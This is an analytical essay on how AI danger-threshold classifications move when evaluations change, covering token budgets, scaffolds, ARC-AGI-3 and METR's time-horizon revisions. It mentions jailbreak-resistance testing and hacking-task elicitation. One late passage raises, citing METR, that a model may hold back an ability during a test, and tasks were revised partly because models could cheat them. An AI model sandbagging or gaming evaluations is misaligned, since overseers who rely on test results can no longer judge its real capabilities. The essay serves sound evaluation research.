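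Jailbreak resistance is also hard to treat as a fixed quantity because it depends on the whole system, not only on the weights. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested variants of an OpenAI model with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, while the variants with full safeguards refused them all. The average jailbreak resistance at a danger level would therefore depend on which variants it included.

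A model's test results can also change after release. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio put the same biology questions to a range of models repeatedly between early October and early November. Most results were flat, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. If a model moves up a level during such a month, a change in the averages may reflect both the move and a real change in how the system behaves.

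### Earlier crossings, longer warnings

Better testing can also change the date a model crosses a threshold. Suppose criminals first use a model in a serious attack in December. The old test would have put the model above the threshold in September, while the new one does so in March. The time between crossing and harm grows from three months to nine, although the attack happens on the same day. This is the zero-time shift from the lung cancer study again, and someone might mistake it for evidence that safeguards had held the attackers off for longer.

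In *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, the statistics writer Allen Downey shows how little such intervals reveal by simulating a cancer for which treatment had no effect. Five-year survival was 95% if the tumour was still local when doctors found it, 72% if it had spread nearby and 17% if it had spread to distant organs. The real figures for colon cancer are similar, at 91%, 74% and 16%. Colon cancer treatment does work, but we couldn't tell that from the survival figures alone. Likewise, there could be a long delay between crossing a threshold and harm even if safeguards achieved nothing.

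More sensitive tests may also pick out models that nobody ever misuses, so a smaller share of crossings will lead to harm. Downey cites melanoma and thyroid cancer, where doctors diagnosed more cases and survival improved while the death rate stayed the same. The AI equivalent of a death rate would be the total harm done in a year with models at every level. Developers can still benefit from the six extra months of warning in the example if they use the time to add protection.

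### Few published averages by danger level

Published averages by danger level seem to be rare for general-purpose models, so readers are currently more likely to see a misleading count than a misleading pair of averages. Much of the public data on safeguards is reported for individual models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and gives the chance that a single attempt will break each model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. In its reports from November 2026, this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four models reliably. It reported that two broke for under $300 each and the other two held. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another leaderboard,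 which scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Other publications group their results, but not by danger level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies, none of which scored above a C- for existential safety. Concordia AI compares model families, and it also compares models whose weights anyone can download with models whose weights are private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the best performance so far in each field. These charts don't sort models into levels, so reclassifying a model cannot change them, although better elicitation can still raise the best result.

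Anyone could calculate the missing averages by combining Gray Swan's figures with the developers' own placements, but it would be hard to make them meaningful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often they test, and how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold. The same model might therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. Averages for a single company would avoid this problem but might cover only a few models, so reclassifying one model could change them a lot.

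The closest thing to a published average concerns specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Sana Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that over 60% of the red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13. She gives no matching figure for the other levels, so readers can't check whether the open-source shares would rise or fall together if a tool were moved up a level.

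The open-source share of red tools could still mislead by itself. If eight of 13 red tools are open source and RAND moved five amber tools up to red, two of them open source, the share would fall from 62% to 56% without any tool becoming less accessible. The assessors also considered availability, so open-source tools may have been more likely to be rated red.

RAND is developing an observatory that will update these assessments continuously and eventually search the web for new tools automatically. The number of red tools could then grow because developers release more of them, because the searches find older tools that the original survey missed, or because assessors change their minds about tools already on the list.

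## How far can the score of an unchanged model move when only the elicitation improves?

The invented models gained five or ten points, but measured gains for real models vary far more. With the weights fixed, better elicitation has raised some scores by more than 35 points out of 100 and left others unchanged. The gain depends largely on what was limiting the model. A larger token budget helps if the model was running out before it finished, and a new scaffold helps if the old one was losing information the model needed.

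### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

Testers limit how many tokens or steps a model may use, mostly to save money. Until late 2025, these limits rarely affected cybersecurity test results, because a model would usually lose track of its work or fail to recover from a mistake long before it reached the limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this was changing. Each reran some of its private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, as described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. To make such long attempts possible, AISI used compaction, in which the scaffold summarises earlier work when the full record gets too long for the model to read at once.

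Both older and newer models did better with a larger token budget, and the newer ones kept improving up to larger budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

AISI illustrates what this could mean for a danger threshold with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points on average. These figures are only illustrative, and AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

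A single late success can matter more than the average score. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity partly depends on whether a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. If a model manages this only after 30 million tokens, a test that stops at 10 million will wrongly place it below Critical.

An attacker could easily afford such budgets. At AISI's limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers must try many tasks several times each. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is roughly what an attacker would have to pay for a success.

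In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber "time horizon" of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the budget in the study with Irregular.

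*AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on the software behind AI agents, tested how well Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could find and exploit known security flaws. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of first attempts with its default token limit and on 45.8% with a limit four times as high. This gain would put it over a threshold of 40% or 45%, but not 50%.

### Which tests respond to a larger budget?

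McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All six used the same scaffold and prompts, and each made ten attempts at every task. They compared scores at the compute budgets typical of published tests with scores at much larger budgets.

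| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

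The two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, already had large budgets, which may be why a further increase added so little. But this can't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely.

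McFadyen and colleagues also analysed two sets of AISI's cyber results, which, unlike these five, test dangerous abilities. One set covered 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, by at least one point for each tenfold increase in token budget. The other set came from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

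The two models that had levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to complete more steps, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of them. A flat curve is therefore reassuring only if the score is low, and even then a different scaffold might raise the score.

These gains depend partly on how the researchers scored the answers. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and on most tests it got full credit if any of them was right. In half the attempts, it also received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

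Even the 8.3 points may overstate what a user would get, since a user may not know which of many answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. Gains from repeated answers are more realistic in cybersecurity, where an attacker can see what worked, than in biology, where counting those gains in full could be over-elicitation.

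On HealthBench, a larger token budget barely changed the results, but repeated submissions raised the share of good answers by about 14 points. A tester who varied only the token limit would have concluded that elicitation made no difference on this test.

### When a scaffold throws away the model's notes

The largest recent gains come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It tests reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities, so no score on it would put a model above a danger threshold. But it shows unusually clearly how much the software around a model can affect its score.

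In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly at these games. The model scored 13.3% on the public set, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the problem to the official test software. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages.

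OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much, because it no longer had to work out each game again at every move.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found an even larger effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tested the next model on a semi-private set of games, with the standard software and with an adapted version that used OpenAI's own methods of managing memory. ARC Prize also varied the "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

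| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's headline comparison is between the best results with each setup, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. The adapted setup added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. It also cost less at every setting, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort, so a larger budget cannot explain the gain.

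The gap remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup in November and 100% with the adapted one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize replied that its official scores come from a basic setup that leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups, because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

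For a danger threshold, the second question usually matters more. OpenAI uses the same memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so an attacker would not need special skill to benefit from them. A long cyberattack also depends on remembering what has already failed. Cyber test software that discarded the model's reasoning after each command could make a dangerous model look harmless.

The change of setup also makes progress on the test look faster. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of about 92 points. But the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. With the standard setup for both, the score would have risen from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the rise and the new setup for the other 37. Readers could not have worked out this split from the table.

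### Scaffolds that made no difference

Other attempts to improve elicitation have barely raised scores. METR measures the time horizon at which a model succeeds half the time, mainly on software tasks and usually with its own general-purpose scaffolds. Critics suspected that this understated what models could do with much more heavily developed commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

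In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested two models with both kinds of scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 used either Claude Code or ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 used either Codex or Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and others rate them before the scaffold carries out the best one.

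Neither product did significantly better. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, Jurkovic recalculated the time horizons many times from random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse.

Jurkovic also wondered whether the products needed more tokens, but raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials either, of models including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

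One likely reason is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check the work as it goes, while METR's tests run without human help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished a task by offering further help to a user who was not there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after finding that it wouldn't work well.

METR's versions of the two products were still "rough around the edges", and Jurkovic thought small changes, such as telling the models not to give up early, might help moderately. A version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might also have done better, although Jurkovic doubted it would more than double the time horizon. Even a smaller gain could take a model past a time horizon that a company had set as a warning level.

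The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world progress of this period came from products like Claude Code rather than better models, and that METR's tests missed it. A reply under the essay pointed out that METR had tested both products. Both sides could be partly right, because a scaffold may help a person working with a model without helping the model work alone. This matters for misuse, since many attackers would work with the model and correct its mistakes.

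METR's result also fits the evidence on token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that more tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which, like METR's tasks, consists of software work. AISI acknowledges that the gains it saw in hacking may not extend to all software engineering. A company therefore cannot assume that a budget large enough for one field will be enough for another.

### Older evidence on elicitation

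Before these studies, the broadest attempt to measure the gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared methods that had been tested on different tasks by converting each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose that someone trained a model with an amount of computing *C*, and that a new method improves its score. If a model without the method would need an amount *C*′ to reach the same score, then:

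compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

A gain of 5 means the method improved the score as much as training with five times the computing power would. Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. One agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming test but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

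Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They often gave only a minimum, based on a larger model that the improved one could beat. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. But Toolformer had learned to use its tools through fine-tuning, which changed its weights. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples in the prompt and the agent scaffold did not change the weights.

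A large compute-equivalent gain also may not push a model over a danger threshold. Giving a model a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a far larger training run would, without helping anyone make a weapon. Still, Davidson and colleagues thought that developers might need a "safety buffer", with protections introduced before a model reached the level considered dangerous. Google's alert thresholds now serve a similar purpose.

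Two groups soon found large gains on hacking tests. In Google's Project Naptime (2024), security researchers gave language models some of the tools a human expert would use, including a debugger and a code browser. On two sets of tests designed by Meta, the best scores rose from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. But the lower figures came from Meta's own published results, and Google also allowed repeated attempts, so the tools may not explain the whole increase.

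Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, got similar results with simpler methods. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), it reached 95% on a set of hacking problems for secondary school students, using only prompts, ordinary tools and several attempts. Earlier teams had reached 29% and 72%, but with different models, so the comparison does not show how far a single unchanged model's score could move.

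The next year, Palisade invited outside teams to enter AI systems in two hacking competitions against humans. *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one and the top 10% of the other. The paper suggests that prizes for outsiders could supplement a developer's own tests, since many teams will try more methods than one laboratory. The teams chose their own models and scaffolds, so this was not a controlled measurement of the elicitation gap either.

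OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is the most direct evidence that strong elicitation can leave a model below a danger threshold. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level in both fields.

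This study changed the weights, so it does not show how far the score of an unchanged model can move. But it was the right test for a model that attackers could download and train further, and a demanding one, because few attackers would have had OpenAI's experience with this kind of training. The result applies only to one model and the methods available in 2025.

### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

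Some researchers think that better elicitation now adds less because training already brings out much of what it used to. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. A model trained this way learns to reason at length, use tools and check its work without a special prompt. The step-by-step prompting that Davidson and colleagues valued highly in 2023 is now largely built in.

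If this is right, testers who allow a similar budget should find little extra ability on tasks like those used in training. METR's comparison fits this. Improving a scaffold by hand may also raise scores less than waiting a few months for the developer's next model.

The argument is weaker for tasks that are hard to score. A computer can quickly check whether a program works, so developers can train on millions of programming problems. They cannot as easily check advice on growing a virus or a plan for a long fraud, so training may leave more ability undiscovered in such areas. A cautious tester could assume that, with better elicitation, a model might do as well on these tasks as it already does on programming. But it is hard to match biological tasks with programming tasks of equal difficulty, and the assumption may not cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

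McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher than older ones at large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. A test with a fixed budget may therefore miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

Those who think the gap is small can reply that extra computing is an expensive way to get modest gains. A user who spends heavily on an old model may get only what a new one will offer cheaply within a year. The price matters less in hacking, where AISI found gains at around $10 an attempt. But at the rate in AISI's illustration, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase in the budget, to roughly $250 an attempt. A criminal group might pay that for a valuable target, though probably not for thousands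 of ordinary ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 results complicate the idea that training closes the gap. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they did badly when the test software removed it. Training may therefore reduce the need for clever prompts but make it more important to test a model in the kind of setup it was trained for. A simple scaffold is not necessarily a handicap, since Opus 4.5 did as well with ReAct as with Claude Code.

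A model may also hold back an ability during a test, a possibility that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) raises for capable models. More tokens or better tools may not reveal that ability.

The gap due to scaffolds seems to have become small on software tasks, at least for the models METR tested, but the gap due to budget has grown on hacking tasks. Biology is harder to judge because the 2026 studies of budgets and scaffolds did not test help with biological weapons, and the closest substitutes gave mixed results. A larger budget made a big difference on expert questions but almost none on medical advice.

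## Did re-measuring old models put any of them on the other side of a line?

The experiments on budgets and scaffolds each changed part of a test. In January 2026, METR changed the whole test behind its best-known measure of AI progress and published old and new results for some of the same models. If we draw a line at two hours, one unchanged model crosses it between the old and new results, but only by a minute. We invented this line for illustration, and METR does not treat a two-hour score as a danger threshold.

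### Ability measured in human time

METR measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the human, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies mainly on expert estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

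chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if *β* is 1, but 7.5 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

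A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If METR replaced a few of the tasks GPT-5 always failed with tasks it could do, the model's measured horizon would rise without any change in the model.

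### From version 1 to version 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could cheat or the scoring had errors. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person needs. That alone can change a model's time horizon, because a model gets more credit for solving a task if the estimate is three hours instead of two.

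METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run its tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed and many other testers use.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with version 1 scores. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some were too old to work with the new software without major changes. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the best when they came out, because they would hardly affect the trend. Its published table gives the old and new estimates for seven models, with confidence intervals in brackets.

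| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| November 2023 GPT-4 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
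| March 2023 GPT-4 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

METR pointed out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set, the scores should have moved less than the intervals allow.

The older models' scores fell and the newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 54 times as long as the March 2023 GPT-4's in version 1 and about 91 times as long in version 1.1. METR's estimate of how long the best models' horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Going from a two-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes three doublings, which would be about 496 days at the old rate and 392 at the new one.

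Some of this difference may come from the choice of models, since the two trends use overlapping but not identical sets. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old scores for the three earliest models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. It considered the new tasks better overall and accepted the change. The comparison with medicine is therefore imperfect, because a scan that finds a hidden metastasis corrects a mistake about the patient, while o3's score of 94 minutes was not necessarily wrong.

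### A line at two hours

METR published no count of models above a line. The counts and averages that follow are new calculations from its table.

With the line at 120 minutes, two of the seven models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, are above it in version 1. In version 1.1, o3 is above it too, so the count rises to three. GPT-5 gained much more than o3 did, but it was already above the line, so its gain does not affect the count.

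We can look for the Will Rogers phenomenon here by keeping each model's old time horizon fixed and using its new one to assign it to a group.

| | Grouped by version 1 | Grouped by version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 120 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Average old horizon above the line | 213.5 | 173.7 |
| Average old horizon below the line | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Average old horizon of all seven | 96.7 | 96.7 |

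Both averages fall because o3's old horizon of 94 minutes lies between them. They also fall if the new horizons are used both before and after o3 changes groups, from 267 to 218 minutes above the line and from 58 to 42 minutes below it.

Between the two published versions, both the scores and the groups change, and the average above the line rises only slightly, from 213.5 minutes to 218.3. Higher scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 add 53.5 minutes to the average, but o3's move into the group lowers it by almost 49.

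The count depends heavily on where the line is.

| Line (minutes) | Above it in version 1 | Above it in version 1.1 | Models that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 | Both GPT-4 versions, downwards |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | o3 and Opus 4, upwards |
| 120 | 2 | 3 | o3, upwards |
| 130 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | GPT-5, upwards |
| 300 | 0 | 1 | Opus 4.5, upwards |

The effect disappears if the line moves from 120 minutes to 130. o3 crosses the 120-minute line by the smallest possible margin. In a separate comparison, METR estimated o3's horizon on the new tasks at 119 minutes with the new software and 116 with the old, both below the line.

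The confidence intervals make the crossing even more doubtful. In METR's version 1.1, o3's interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes, so o3 could be on either side of the 120-minute line. GPT-5 scores 214 minutes, but its interval starts at 117, so even GPT-5 is not clearly above the line.

A strict tester might count a model only if its whole interval is above the line. That count also rises, from zero to one, but the model that crosses is Opus 4.5, whose interval narrowed because METR had added more long tasks. A cautious tester might count every model that could be above the line, as some developers do when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. That count stays at four. The same re-measurement therefore adds o3, Opus 4.5 or no model to the count, depending on how the tester treats uncertainty.

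The table also lists version 1 scores for five models with no new score. Two of these, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122, were above the line. Counting every model in each column therefore gives a fall from four models above the line to three, although the count rises from two to three among the models that METR measured both ways. Two others, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, were just below the line at 114 and 109 minutes. Rises of a little over 5% and 10% respectively would have taken them across, and all the recent models with two scores rose by at least 7%.

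### New tasks or new software?

METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to the software. To check the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Old tasks only | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
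| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

A new setup can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. METR's software change would have moved o3 below a line at 80 minutes, and Sonnet 4.5 would have risen above a line at 150 minutes.

o3's fall is better established than Sonnet 4.5's rise. METR compared each model's results task by task and found a statistically significant difference for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better with Vivaria. It concluded that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts had improved their performance slightly, for reasons it did not know. Sonnet 4.5's gain of 42 minutes may be due to chance, even though it is larger than o3's loss of 16 minutes.

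A later test may not be a better one. Inspect is more widely used, and METR had good reasons to adopt it, but it was slightly worse at eliciting o3's capabilities. METR also found no significant gain from using Claude Code and Codex, which are more elaborate, instead of its own scaffolds.

METR ran three of the models on the new tasks with both kinds of software as well, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. For o3, the four results are:

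| o3's time horizon (minutes) | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

o3's result is 25 minutes higher on the new test than on the old one. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds three. If the software changes first, that change lowers the result by 16 minutes and the tasks then add 41. The split depends on the order, as it did when dividing a rise in the number of dangerous models between new models and better tests, but the new tasks account for most of o3's rise either way.

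It is less clear which change lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to about five, because whichever is applied first accounts for roughly three of the four minutes. For Sonnet 3.7, all four results are between 56 and 59 minutes, so neither change made much difference.

Inspect probably didn't contribute to one of the falls at the bottom of the table. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, even though METR ran it on the new tasks with Vivaria, before the model became unavailable.

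### The same attempts, a different curve

In March 2026, METR changed some scores again without running new tests, because it had found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The calculation included a penalty for steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve a little too flat. According to METR's review of its methods, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

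The mistake inflated the strongest models' horizons because those models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so nearly all the evidence about them comes from the high part of the curve. A flatter curve through those successes does not fall to 50% until the tasks are much longer. For weak models, which fail most tasks, the same mistake tended to make the horizon too short.

This correction resembles the regrading of prostate biopsies, in which pathologists read the same slides by a different standard, because the models, tasks and recorded attempts stayed the same. Lowering o3's score of 121 minutes by 1% would put it back below the two-hour line, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would stay above it even if their scores were cut by 20%.

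Other choices in the analysis matter as much, especially for models near the limit of what the tasks can measure. In one check, METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because removing the few real failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve of success against task length steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The change would have moved Opus 4.6 below a ten-hour line for 50% reliability and above a two-hour line for 80% reliability.

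METR (2026) had described a related problem in January. A model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks that it only occasionally completes, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. A model might therefore drop below a regulatory threshold based on the 80% horizon after it had improved.

When METR fitted other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. A simpler version of METR's own curve, with the same steepness for every model, gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fitting.

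The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. Removing these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on five AI research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench, and these account for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Even so, whether Opus 4.6 is above or below an eight-hour line depends on a handful of tasks.

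### Scores move more than trends

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, examines how much METR's results depend on its measurements of how long tasks take people. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, and leaves out those who tried and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

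Such errors can leave the trend unchanged because they affect old and new models alike. If every horizon is really 2.3 times as long as METR reported, each doubling still takes the same time. But the errors can change how many models are above a fixed line. Adding 28% to each of the seven scores from version 1.1 would move Opus 4 above 120 minutes and raise the count from three to four. Multiplying every score by 2.3 would raise the count to five, and dividing by 2.3 would reduce it to one.

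METR's task times probably have errors in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are generally too long for a professional who already knows the project, because the people it hires come to each task with little background. METR also suspects it has overestimated the times for many of its longest tasks. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

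The trend could also be distorted if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Task length in minutes may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The fall in one GPT-4 version's score from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may thus reflect only a small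 difference in measured ability, and a line drawn in that range would be easy to cross in either direction.

A stable past trend does not give a firm date for when AI will reach a line that no model has yet crossed. The essay *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

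### Harder tasks in November

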